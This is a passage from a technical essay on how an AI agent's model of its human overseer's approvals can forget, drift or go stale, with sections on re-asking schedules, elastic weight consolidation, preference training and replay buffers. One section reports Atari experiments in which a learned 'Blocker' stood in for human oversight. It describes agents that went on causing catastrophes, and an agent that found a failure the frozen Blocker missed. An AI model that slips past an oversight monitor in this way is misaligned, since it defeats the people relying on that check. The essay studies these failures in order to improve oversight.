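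But silence on deletion is not evidence that her view is unchanged. She may have had no occasion to mention it, or the agent may not have asked, and it has no reason to start asking if its confidence never fades.

Accurate predictions on other cases don't settle the matter either. Goel and colleagues prove that when answers contain no noise, the prediction error on the cases that come up goes to zero with either kind of forgetting, whether or not the data cover every direction. In one example, they estimated the two coefficients of a simple system twice, using a different input each time. The prediction error went to zero in both runs, but the runs settled on different values, and both sets of estimates were wrong. Likewise, an overseer model can predict every judgment about purchases correctly and still be wrong about deletion.

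### Letting uncertainty grow with time

A Bayesian random-walk model assumes that each coefficient takes a small random step up or down every month, so the old estimate remains the best guess but becomes less reliable as time passes. Political scientists model judges' changing views in the same way.

If the steps have a covariance matrix $Q$, the monthly update is just

$$P \leftarrow P + Q.$$

When a label arrives, the model applies the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. From here on $P$ holds actual variances, not multiples of the variance $s^2$ of one label, and the gain is $Px/(s^2 + x^\top P x)$. Goel and colleagues show that with $Q = 0$ and $s^2 = 1$, the filter reduces to recursive least squares without forgetting. So the two approaches differ only in how they age evidence, with discounting multiplying the variance at every label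 and the random walk adding a fixed amount per month.

The difference is large for a rare kind of case. Suppose the deletion estimate has a variance of 0.01, a standard error of 10 percentage points. About nine labels would produce this if the overseer answers against her own view one time in ten, since each label then has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. If 100 labels a week then arrive on other matters, uniform forgetting with $\gamma = 0.99$ quadruples the variance in ten days, while directional forgetting leaves it unchanged. A random walk that adds 0.002 a month raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.034 after a year.

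Of the three, only the random walk ties confidence to elapsed time. The designer can also set a different rate for each feature, or let changes on different features be correlated. If the entry of $Q$ that links spending and deletion is positive, an unexpected approval of purchases also raises the deletion estimate. This is useful if the overseer is becoming more relaxed in general. It is harmful if she has changed her mind only about spending, so zero is the safer setting for a partial change.

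The argument for directional forgetting is that it doesn't need a drift rate, and nobody has a reliable one for deletion. A drift of 0.002 a month would typically change her average answer by about 7 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 29-week record, which is too little to distinguish from the noise in 29 labels. A designer would therefore have to guess the rate or borrow it from other people's records. Directional forgetting also avoids asking the overseer again about views she will hold for life.

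A steady random walk also describes sudden changes poorly. With 0.002 of variance added each month, a typical monthly step is 4.5 points, so a jump from 10% to 90% approval would be 18 times the usual size. For a while, the filter treats the contrary labels as noise. At a variance of 0.01, the gain is $0.01/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.1$, so the first contrary label moves the estimate only a tenth of the way toward that label.

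An agent can use both methods. It can discount old evidence along the features that new labels bear on, to follow sudden changes on busy topics, and add a little variance each month to everything else. For rare cases where mistakes are serious, the monthly increase seems worth having even if its rate is a rough guess. Too high a rate leads to some unnecessary questions for the overseer, but an agent that never asks may act for years on a view she has dropped.

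### When to ask again

The random walk turns this into a schedule. Let $v$ be the variance just after the overseer last confirmed her view, $q$ the growth per month and $L$ the highest variance at which the agent may act without asking. The agent asks after

$$m = \frac{L - v}{q}$$

months. With $v = 0.01$, $q = 0.002$ and $L = 0.04$, that is $0.03/0.002 = 15$ months.

The result depends heavily on $q$. If the true rate is ten times higher, the agent should have asked after six weeks, and if it is ten times lower, the agent could have waited twelve and a half years.

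With a label variance of 0.09, a single answer at the limit lowers the variance from 0.04 to about 0.028, and the next question is due six months later. Returning to the original 0.01 takes seven answers, and the next question is then due after 15 months. Asking one question at a time therefore keeps the variance under the limit with about a third as many answers, though the variance stays closer to the limit on average. It also avoids relying on seven answers from one sitting, which are unlikely to be independent.

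The limit itself should depend on what a mistake costs. Suppose a round of questions costs $k$ and brings the variance back to $v$, and that acting on the estimate costs $C$ times its variance each month. If the agent asks every $m$ months, the variance averages $v + qm/2$ and the monthly cost is

$$\frac{k}{m} + C\left(v + \frac{qm}{2}\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

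$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{Cq}}, \qquad L = v + qm = v + \sqrt{\frac{2kq}{C}}.$$

The limit should be lower where mistakes do more harm. If 0.04 is the right limit for one kind of case, and mistakes on another kind do four times as much harm but everything else is the same, the limit for the second kind is 0.025, and the agent asks after 7.5 months instead of 15.

This formula weights errors in both directions equally, but a wrong deletion is worse than a wrong refusal to delete. An agent that keeps refusing deletions after the overseer has relaxed causes some inconvenience, while one that keeps deleting because she approved two years ago does lasting damage if she no longer approves. The limit should therefore be much lower for an old approval than for an old refusal, even if the model's uncertainty is the same for both.

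### Networks that learn their own features

Everything so far assumes fixed features. A neural network changes its features as it trains, so the combination of features that marks a deletion this month may not mark one next month, and stored evidence about that combination loses its meaning.

In *Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks for Non-Stationary Data*, Kurle and colleagues (2020) approximate the probability distribution over a neural network's weights by a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight and no correlations between weights. This Gaussian can't represent that the sum of two weights is well known while each one is uncertain, which is what we would learn from a label on a purchase from one company. So the researchers also store the raw examples whose evidence the Gaussian captures badly. Their update did better than existing methods on streaming data.

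"Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks for Non-Stationary Data" handles change with either Bayesian forgetting, which fades past evidence much as a discount factor does, or a Gaussian diffusion process, which spreads out the distributions over the weights over time, much as a random walk does. An overseer model of this kind could keep some of the 29 deletion labels unchanged in memory. But examples are kept because they are hard to summarise, not because they are rare or dangerous to get wrong, so the memory could equally fill up with outdated refusals of purchases. Diffusion also acts on the weights, and because spending and deletion share many of them, it can't easily make the model less certain about one without making it less certain about the other.

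A simpler option is to keep the network's features and track only the linear layer on top of them. *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data* (Titsias et al., 2024) does this with features that can come from a pretrained network, and uses a drift coefficient to set how much the linear weights forget. The random-walk calculations above then apply with little change, except that a shared drift coefficient can't give deletion a slower rate than spending. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) applies directional forgetting to neural features, restoring uncertainty only along features where a prediction has just been unexpectedly wrong.

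## Experiments on what networks forget when new labels leave old cases out

The linear models above store evidence about deletion in a separate matrix entry, which a designer can leave unchanged. A neural network has no such entry, so continuing to train it on only the newest labels can erase a judgment that none of those labels contradicts.

### How shared weights lose a judgment

McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with simple sums, as French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on the 17 sums with a 1 in them, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it only on the 17 corresponding sums with a 2. Accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth, even though learning that 2+7 is 9 gives no reason to change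 the answer to 1+7. By contrast, in an earlier experiment, people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cues and different answers, and they forgot the first list only gradually.

A model with three weights can show the cause. Suppose it scores a purchase as $a+b$ and a deletion as $a+c$, and turns a score $s$ into an approval probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. All three weights start at −1, so both scores are −2 and the model gives each kind of case a 12% chance of approval. The overseer then approves a run of purchases. Training on each approval raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, because they contribute equally to the score, and leaves $c$ unchanged. When the purchase score reaches +2, an 88% chance of approval, $a$ and $b$ have each risen to +1. The deletion score is now $1-1=0$, so the model's estimate for deletions has risen from 12% to 50%, even though the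 overseer labeled no deletions.

Raising $b$ alone by 4 would have fitted the purchases equally well and left deletion at 12%, but the purchase labels don't favour that solution. Replay is based on the idea that mixing old cases into the training, here the deletion refusals, would favour it.

Sharing weights also lets a network generalise from one case to similar ones. French reviews methods that reduce the sharing, for example by letting only a few units respond to each input. These methods reduce forgetting, but the network then generalises less well to new cases. Earlier training on a broad sample of a regular domain can also reduce forgetting, and in one study it made the interference disappear. This is encouraging for overseer models that start from a pretrained language model, although such models still forget in the experiments below.

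A network that gives wrong answers may still retain some of what it learned. Some networks that fail every old test relearn the material much faster than they first learned it, though later work found cases where they don't. Fast relearning would help little when the model is used to decide what to delete, because the next label may be a week away and the first mistake is permanent.

### An agent that forgot and a Blocker that did not

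The Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues are an early case in which forgetting undid a human's safety judgments. Some agents played under the Blocker, a model trained to stand in for the human. Others received only a penalty for each catastrophe once the human had stopped watching. In Pong, this penalty exceeded the most reward an agent could collect in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worth it, but the agent kept causing them at a low, steady rate.

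There were two plausible explanations. The agent picked its moves at random according to learned probabilities, so it might have chosen a forbidden one by chance. Or further training might have erased what it had learned. To separate these, Saunders and colleagues took the agent that played under the Blocker and counted its forbidden attempts with and without random choice, and with and without further learning:

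| How the agent chose moves | Learning rate | Forbidden attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probabilities | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| At random, by learned probabilities | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0 | 0 |

The rate fell only when the learning rate was zero. It rose when the randomness was removed but learning continued, which chance alone can't explain. Forgetting would also explain why the probability of a forbidden move kept fluctuating widely after the agent had mastered the game.

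The agent forgot, but the Blocker, which had stopped learning, did not. In Pong, the Blocker remained effective even against an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. An overseer model that keeps training on new labels could forget in the same way as the agent. Freezing the model avoids forgetting but also preserves its gaps. An early Road Runner Blocker worked well until the agent, after 16 million frames, found a way of dying in a corner of the screen. The Blocker failed to recognise it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

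*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2016) traces an agent's forgetting to its own success. As the agent learns to avoid a danger, examples of that danger become rare in its training data. They eventually drop out of a store of recent experience, and even if the agent samples evenly from everything it has seen, their share shrinks toward zero. In the paper's toy game, Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more reward for being higher up but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent soon learns to turn back in time, but with more training it starts always walking uphill and falls off.

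Their remedy is a second network, the fear model. After each fatal fall, the last few positions go into its danger store and the earlier ones into its safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, however rare falls have become, and learns to predict whether a catastrophe is close. The agent's training then subtracts a multiple of that prediction from the value of each move. In Adventure Seeker, all agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. The results on Atari were less uniform. In Seaquest, the agent scored more but died about as often as before.

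Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the agent more of its past catastrophes, without a fear model, and this did no better than the standard method. So part of the benefit came from warning the agent several steps ahead. An overseer model doesn't plan moves, so the useful part for it is probably the separate store. Giving refused deletions a fixed share of every training batch would stop 60 purchases a week from crowding them out. But while falling off a hill is always bad, an overseer can change her mind about deletion, and a store that never drops anything would keep her old refusals.

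### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a way to protect old learning without a separate network for it. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and then makes the important ones harder to move. After the old training, with the weights at $\theta^*$, the network learns the new data by minimising

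$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the new data. The second pulls each weight $\theta_i$ back toward its old value, like a spring with stiffness $F_i$. This stiffness is the weight's importance, or how strongly the network's predictions on the old data respond to small changes in it. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts overall.

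To test this method, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled, with a different fixed shuffle for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier shuffles. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. Penalising changes more for weights that mattered more to the first task allowed the network to do both. On sets of ten Atari games, an agent with plain training never learned to play more than one, while an agent trained with the method learned several. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that the method forgets much less than plain training but learns new tasks slightly less efficiently.

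These tasks never contradict one another. A shuffled 3 is still a 3, and the rules of one Atari game don't change when the agent learns another. But when a person changes their mind, the weights that encode the abandoned view need to change, and elastic weight consolidation penalizes changing them heavily because they were important to the old data.

This can fail badly in the three-weight model. Suppose the old data are the 1,740 refused purchases and 29 refused deletions from the running example. Each label adds the same amount to the importance of every weight in its score. Taking that amount as one unit, $a$ has an importance of 1,769, $b$ of 1,740 and $c$ of 29. The springs on $a$ and $b$ are therefore almost equally stiff. They slow the change the overseer wants on purchases, but they don't shift it away from the shared weight $a$. If enough approvals arrive to lift the purchase score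 to +2 anyway, half of the rise still comes from $a$, and the deletion estimate again ends at about 50%.

If the designers instead calculate importance from the 29 deletions alone, only $a$ has a spring. Training then raises $b$, and the deletion estimate stays at 12%. But to do this, the designers have to know in advance which of the overseer's views have changed.

Using a single importance per weight is also a simplification. The full calculation would record that deletion depends on the sum $a+c$, so the model could offset a rise in $a$ by lowering $c$, but for a network with a billion weights that record would have $10^{18}$ entries. Even the full version would resist the change on purchases. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule as a stand-in for the old data, so a perfect version with $\lambda = 1$ would give roughly the same result as training on all labels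 equally. In the running example, a model trained that way keeps refusing purchases for more than six months. Lowering $\lambda$ weakens the penalty on every weight by the same factor, so deletion loses protection as fast as spending does.

The review *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring* reports that methods of this type break down as tasks become more misaligned, and that they need careful tuning to balance forgetting against rigidity.

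### Preference training in language models

More recent experiments train language models on one set of human preferences after another. This is closer to updating an overseer model, although the preferences come from many people and are about the quality of chatbot answers.

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six preference datasets in sequence, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, instruction following and truthfulness. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in a task's score from the end of training on that task to the end of the sequence. The figures below average three measures of answer quality, two based on overlap with reference answers and one based on another language model's judgments.

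| Method | Backward transfer | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | −13.4 | 22.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −8.8 | 26.1 |
| Replay of stored examples | −4.5 | 32.2 |
| Separate prompts for new learning (L2P) | +1.9 | 18.8 |
| LifeAlign | +0.9 | 37.7 |
| Training on all six at once | – | 38.0 |

LifeAlign combines replay with two other methods. Its loss function makes examples that the model already gets right change the model less, so that repeated training doesn't distort them. After each task, it also compares the change in the weights with the changes from earlier tasks. It keeps the part that points in new directions and halves the part that overlaps with the old ones. The weight comparison helped more than the loss function. Without either, backward transfer measured by the language model's verdicts was −7.0. The loss function alone improved it to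 −4.5, the weight comparison alone to about zero, and both together to +1.3.

Both devices assume that old preferences remain valid, as does the objective of Li and colleagues, which adds up performance on every preference so far. If an overseer reverses her view on spending, the new update largely undoes an earlier one, so it lies along an old direction and LifeAlign would halve it. The loss function would also penalize the updated model most on outdated refusals in the replay store, because the model correctly disagrees with them.

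In *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested their method on answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and continuing film reviews. The method stores some examples from each old task together with target probabilities for the candidate answers. While the model learns a new task, the method raises the penalty on any old task whose probabilities drift too far from these targets. Automatic preference models scored the results from 0 to 1. Plain supervised training in sequence had a final average of 0.720 and a backward transfer of −0.043. Adding elastic weight consolidation gave 0.736 and −0.013, while COPR gave 0.778 and −0.019. Retraining on all the data with reinforcement learning from human feedback reached 0.786.

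COPR thus forgot slightly more than elastic weight consolidation but still scored much higher at the end. L2P is a starker example in the *LifeAlign* table, with the best backward transfer and the worst final score. A model that learns little can forget only a little, which is why COPR's forgetting score improved when Zhang and colleagues removed one part of its training objective, although its final average fell.

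Their comparison also includes CPPO, which repeatedly updates a reward model. A reward model is trained on human ratings to score outputs, so it resembles an overseer model more than a chatbot does. The method protects the reward model's important weights in much the same way as elastic weight consolidation. CPPO ended at 0.742, and Zhang and colleagues call its reward model a significant bottleneck when the tasks differ.

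### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Supervised training gives a model the correct answer and makes that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that receive a high reward more likely. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning prevents forgetting.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained an image-and-text model on seven question-answering tasks, one after another. With supervised training, accuracy on a task ended an average of 10.4 points below its best. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, the average drop was 2.3 points. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with supervised training and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO.

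The comparison is imperfect because the supervised runs used a learning rate ten times higher, which by itself could cause more forgetting. GRPO also learned less on some tasks, finishing at 41.3% on questions about pathology images, where supervised training reached 62.2%. GRPO's final average was still higher, at 60.0% compared with 54.0% for supervised training.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that the seven datasets were two to seven years older than the model, which may already have been trained on similar material. They built a sequence of five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025. Under supervised training, average accuracy fell from 62.8%, measured just after the model learned each task, to 40.3% at the end of the sequence. Under GRPO it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%, and under GSPO, a related method,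 from 70.1% to 55.9%.

Reinforcement learning does cause forgetting, and much more than the first experiment suggested, but supervised training caused the most forgetting in both studies. The finding about supervised training matters most for an overseer model, because such a model normally learns by supervised training on labels.

Designers could in principle train an overseer model by reinforcement, letting it guess her answer and rewarding a match. The theory that Lai and colleagues offer suggests why this might protect old judgments. Under their assumptions, the expected disturbance to earlier learning is roughly

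$$\text{disturbance from reinforcement} \approx \operatorname{Var}(\text{reward}) \times \text{disturbance from supervised training}.$$

If the model guesses right with probability $p$ and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4 and close to zero when the model is almost always right.

It is also close to zero when the model is almost always wrong, which is a serious drawback after the overseer changes her mind. Suppose she now approves a purchase, but the model gives "approve" a probability of only 0.1%. GRPO in this experiment sampled eight answers per question, so the chance that at least one of them is "approve" is $1 - 0.999^8$, or 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of attempts, all eight answers earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Supervised training changes the model most on such labels. Reinforcement learning could therefore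 preserve her view on deletion partly by failing to learn her new view on spending.

Both papers also discuss a common safeguard, a penalty on how far the model's answers move during training. Lai and colleagues found that removing it hardly changed final accuracy but made training unstable. Luo and colleagues explain that the penalty measures movement only on the new task's questions. In an overseer model, it would therefore limit how fast predictions about purchases change, but not predictions about deletion.

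Their alternative, CPO, records which weights changed most during each task and penalises later changes to them. With CPO, accuracy was 69.7% just after each task and 67.3% at the end. But after 1,740 spending labels, the weights that changed most may well be the ones that encode the old view on spending, so CPO has the same weakness as elastic weight consolidation.

### Why the usual forgetting score penalises a correct update

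For $N$ tasks, with $m_{k,i}$ as the score on task $i$ after training on task $k$, backward transfer is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(m_{N,i} - m_{i,i}\right).$$

Lai and colleagues subtract the best score at any stage instead of $m_{i,i}$. Either way, a model loses points whenever it stops giving an old answer. This is reasonable for sums or digits, where the right answers don't change, but when an overseer has changed her mind, both measures count the correction as forgetting.

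Take the 2,900 labels from before week 30 in the running example, and suppose for simplicity that they contain no slips and that the model matched all of them before the update. Four possible updates then score as follows, in percentage points:

| What the update does | Change on all old labels | Change averaged over the four kinds | What the model now gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the new view on spending, keeps the rest | −60 | −25 | Nothing |
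| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | Spending |
| Learns the new view on spending, loses deletion | −61 | −50 | Deletion |
| Keeps the old view on spending, loses deletion | −1 | −25 | Spending and deletion |

The perfect update scores nearly the worst on all old labels, one point better than an update that would destroy records. Giving each kind of case equal weight makes the loss of the deletion judgments visible. But the model that learned nothing still scores best, and the perfect update then ties with the one that gets both spending and deletion wrong.

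A better test compares the old and new models with what the overseer thinks now:

1. The designers choose the same number of test cases from each kind and keep them out of training.
2. Around the time of the update, the overseer answers these cases afresh, without seeing any earlier answers.
3. Both the model from before the update and the one from after it predict her answer to each case.
4. The designers compare the two models' accuracy separately for each kind.

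If $z_j$ is her fresh answer to case $x_j$, and the brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, the score for a kind with $n$ test cases is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big([f_{\text{new}}(x_j) = z_j] - [f_{\text{old}}(x_j) = z_j]\Big).$$

A positive score means the model has learned her changed judgment, and a negative score means it has lost one she still holds. A perfect update scores +100 points on spending and 0 elsewhere. An update that also loses her judgments on deletion scores −100 there, and one that changes nothing scores 0 throughout. Her slips affect the score only on cases where the two models disagree, because a case on which they agree contributes zero whatever she answers. If one answer in ten is a slip, the gain on spending shrinks from 100 points to about 80.

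Gains and losses can cancel out within one kind of case, for example if she now approves software purchases but still refuses travel. The designers should therefore also count the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

Rare kinds need more test cases than the record contains. If the updated model made no new errors on 50 deletion cases, the designers could be 95% confident that the update spoiled fewer than about 6% of such judgments. The record contains only 29 deletions, and training needs those, so the designers would have to invent realistic cases for most of the test. Fifty cases for each of the four kinds makes 200 questions, or two weeks of labels at her usual rate. She would have to answer them in small batches, since the testers of Anthropic's coding agent grew less careful as the number of prompts grew.

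## Experiments on replaying older labels, including ones that are out of date

Replay stores some of the overseer's older labels and mixes them into training on new ones, so a network learning about purchases, for example, still has to judge deletions correctly. Replay reduced forgetting in the *LifeAlign* experiments, but a stored label may record a view the overseer has since dropped, and replaying it teaches the model that view again.

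### How replay works

Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, use the standard form of replay, in which training minimises the sum of two average losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{(x,y)\in N} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M} \ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

$N$ is the set of new labels, $M$ is the replay buffer (a limited store of older labels), and $\ell$ is the penalty for a prediction $f_\theta(x)$ that differs from the recorded answer $y$. Because each term is an average, 100 new labels count as much as 500 stored ones.

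Once the buffer is full, something has to decide which labels stay. Most methods use reservoir sampling:

1. The system stores every label until all $m$ slots are full.
2. When label number $t$ arrives, the system admits it with probability $m/t$.
3. An admitted label overwrites a stored one chosen at random.

After $t$ labels, this gives each one the same chance, $m/t$, of being in the buffer. The next label enters with probability $m/(t+1)$ and overwrites any particular entry with probability $1/(t+1)$, so an existing entry stays with probability $t/(t+1)$. An earlier label's chance of being in the buffer is then $\frac{m}{t}\cdot\frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{m}{t+1}$, the same as the new label's.

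### A kind of case that supplies 1% of the labels

By the end of week 29 in the running example, the overseer has given 2,900 labels. A 500-slot buffer filled by reservoir sampling holds about 300 labels on spending, 150 on scheduling, 45 on data sharing and 5 on deletion. The buffer has the same proportions as the full record, so it holds about five deletion labels no matter how many years the record covers.

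The five stored refusals help, but the combined loss gives them little weight. Deletions make up 1% of the buffer and 1% of the week's new labels, so the week's single deletion label has as much weight as all five stored refusals together. If that label is a mistaken approval, and the model estimates one approval probability per kind of case, its estimate for deletions rises to 50%.

A reserved quota changes this. With 125 slots for each kind, the buffer can keep all 29 deletion labels. The system can also draw its replayed examples equally from the four kinds, so that deletions make up a quarter of them:

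| Buffer and sampling | Deletion labels stored | Deletions among replayed examples | Estimate for deletion after one mistaken approval | Estimate for purchases after week 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 5 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Quota of 125 per kind, all entries equally likely | 29 | 7% | 12% | 66% |
| Quota of 125 per kind, equal share for each kind | 29 | 25% | 4% | 71% |

The last column shows that quotas also help with the judgment that changed. The overseer now approves purchases, and quotas leave fewer of her old refusals in the replayed material. This helps only because purchases are the most common kind of case. If she changed her mind about deletion instead, equal shares would keep the estimate below 50% for more than six months.

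Quotas also require someone to sort the cases into kinds. Many methods instead reserve space for each answer. Equal space for approvals and refusals wouldn't protect the deletion cases, because refused purchases could fill nearly all the space for refusals.

### How much to replay, and when

For an overseer model, training time matters more than storage, because every replayed example takes computation. Storage is rarely the limit, since 100 labels a week for ten years come to about 52,000 short entries, and a system can keep them all.

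Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They trained language models on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, and kept all the earlier text on disk. Without replay, a model with 560 million parameters ended with a loss of about 3.3 across the three languages. The loss was about 3.0 when old text made up half of every batch, and between those two values when it made up a quarter.

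Replaying at 25% takes a third more computation per new token, and replaying at 50% takes twice as much as no replay. Abbes and colleagues found that going from no replay to 25% was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but going from 25% to 50% was a worse use. They also tried adding Reptile, a method that takes little computation. Every 500 batches, it moves the weights nine tenths of the way back to where they were 500 batches earlier. Combining it with replay reduced forgetting further at every model size.

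These shares come from huge bodies of text and may not suit a few thousand labels. A high replay share adds very little computation for a small model. The bigger drawback is that the model learns her new views more slowly.

The timing of replay matters too. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) spaces out replay sessions the way people space out revision, at intervals of 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days. A "day" here is the distance the model's weights moved during the first 24 training steps on a new task. Each earlier task has a quota of 2% of its data, held in its own buffer.

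On one order of 15 language tasks, they compared schedules with the same amount of replay:

| Replay schedule within each new task | Average final score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps grow (1, 2, 4, 7, 15, …) | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| Gaps double (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, …) | 42.3 | −2.6 |
| Gaps stay equal | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| Gaps shrink | 37.2 | −7.8 |

Replaying at growing intervals worked only slightly better than replaying at equal intervals, while leaving most replay until late was clearly worse, probably because weights change fastest at the start of a new task, when old learning most needs protection. Feng and colleagues also found that timing replay by how much the weights had changed scored 1.2 points higher than timing it by the number of steps.

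Their timing restarts with each task and doesn't depend on how long ago a person gave a label. After a person changes her mind, early replay could even be harmful. It would protect what the model has learned about her views on deletion just as the weights start to change, but it would also replay the largest number of her old purchase refusals just as the model starts to learn that she now approves purchases.

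### How stale labels pull against new ones

A stale label is a stored label that the overseer would no longer give. Abbes and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning systems often keep only the most recent experience because their designers expect older data to be out of date. Supervised continual learning usually samples evenly from all past data. If an overseer's judgments about spending have changed but those about deletion still hold, a model of the overseer needs to replay only recent labels for spending, but labels from the whole past for deletion.

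Ashrafee and colleagues describe the harm from stale labels in terms of gradients, the directions in which the training examples push the weights. Let $G_{\text{new}}$ be the average push from current examples of a changed class, and $G_{\text{old}}$ the push from examples that predate the change. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the class's stored examples is up to date, the combined push is

$$G = G_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,G_{\text{new}}.$$

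Efficiency here is the cosine of the angle between $G$ and $G_{\text{new}}$, which is 1 when training moves the weights straight towards the new behaviour. If the old and new examples push the weights equally strongly and at right angles to each other, and the buffer is entirely stale, the efficiency is 0.71. Replacing all the stale examples raises it to 1.

A reversed opinion produces a worse conflict than this. If the model gives a purchase an approval probability $p$, a new approval pushes its score up with strength $1-p$, and an old refusal of the same purchase pushes the score down with strength $p$. The two always point in opposite directions. With the weights from the formula above, they balance when $(1+\alpha)(1-p) = (1-\alpha)p$, or

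$$p = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}.$$

With a fully stale buffer, the model settles at 50% however long it trains. Reservoir sampling refreshes the buffer slowly. Ten weeks after the change, 10 of the 39 weeks on record reflect the new view, so $\alpha$ is 0.26 and the estimate is 63%. The estimate reaches 75% after 29 weeks, when training on all labels equally would reach only 50%. Even so, an agent that acts only when confident would keep asking about purchases for months.

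Ashrafee and colleagues estimate how many stale entries reservoir sampling removes by chance. If a buffer has $m$ slots shared equally by $K$ classes, each class holds $m/K$ entries. When $n$ new labels arrive and $n$ is much smaller than $m$, each entry has about an $n/m$ chance of being overwritten, so the expected number of stale entries replaced is

$$\frac{m}{K}\times\frac{n}{m} = \frac{n}{K}.$$

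With 500 slots, 10 classes and 100 new labels, the new labels replace about 10 of the 50 stale entries and leave about 40. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every new label enters the buffer. Under true reservoir sampling, if 5,000 labels came before, only about 10 of the 100 new ones enter, and they replace about one stale entry.

### Flushing and refilling the buffer

Their remedy, adaptive memory realignment, replaces a class's stored examples once a test suggests that the class has changed. For each class in the new data that the model has met before, the method does the following:

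1. It runs the stored examples and the new ones through a fixed, pretrained network and records how uncertain the network is about each.
2. It compares the two sets of uncertainties with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
3. If the gap is too large to be chance, it deletes every stored example of that class.
4. It fills the empty slots with newly labelled examples of the same class.

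The model then trains on the new data and the buffer together, while stored examples of unchanged classes stay where they are.

To test this, Ashrafee and colleagues built versions of four image collections in which old classes come back looking different. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10 classes each, which arrived two at a time, while CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have 100 and 200 classes and arrived in ten stages. The researchers made the returning classes look different by permuting the images. They combined the method with five kinds of replay and compared it with full relearning, which retrains on a complete set of new labels for the changed classes. The final accuracies for plain replay on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

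| Buffer size | Number of changes | No adaptation | Flush and refill | Full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 34.4 | – | – |
| 500 | 1 | 32.4 | 51.9 | 56.0 |
| 500 | 2 | 29.3 | 49.3 | 46.9 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 66.2 | – | – |
| 5,000 | 1 | 47.6 | 73.9 | 75.3 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 |

Flushing and refilling recovered most of what full relearning did. Both methods beat the run with no change, except with 5,000 slots and two changes, probably because a change brings fresh labels for old classes, which the unchanged runs never get. Flushing and refilling matched full relearning less closely with some other kinds of replay. With 500 slots and one change, it trailed by 9 points in one case and by less than 1 in two others.

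Flushing and refilling could also lower scores. On Tiny-ImageNet, where 500 slots leave room for two or three images of each of the 200 classes, one of the stronger replay methods scored 10.7% after two changes with no adaptation and 7.3% with flushing and refilling. Ashrafee and colleagues recommend 5,000 slots for collections of that size.

Larger buffers made the changes more damaging. In the table, one change lowered the score by 2 points with 500 slots and by nearly 19 with 5,000. Some of this is because the small-buffer model scored lower before the change, and on CIFAR-10 the large buffer still gave the higher score afterward. But on Fashion-MNIST, one replay method scored 63.1% after two changes with the small buffer and 58.5% with the large one, although the large buffer had been better when nothing changed. Ashrafee and colleagues suspect that a model with a small buffer forgets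 its outdated learning sooner and so adapts more easily. Storing more of an overseer's labels can therefore make a model of her judgments worse unless something also checks whether those labels still hold.

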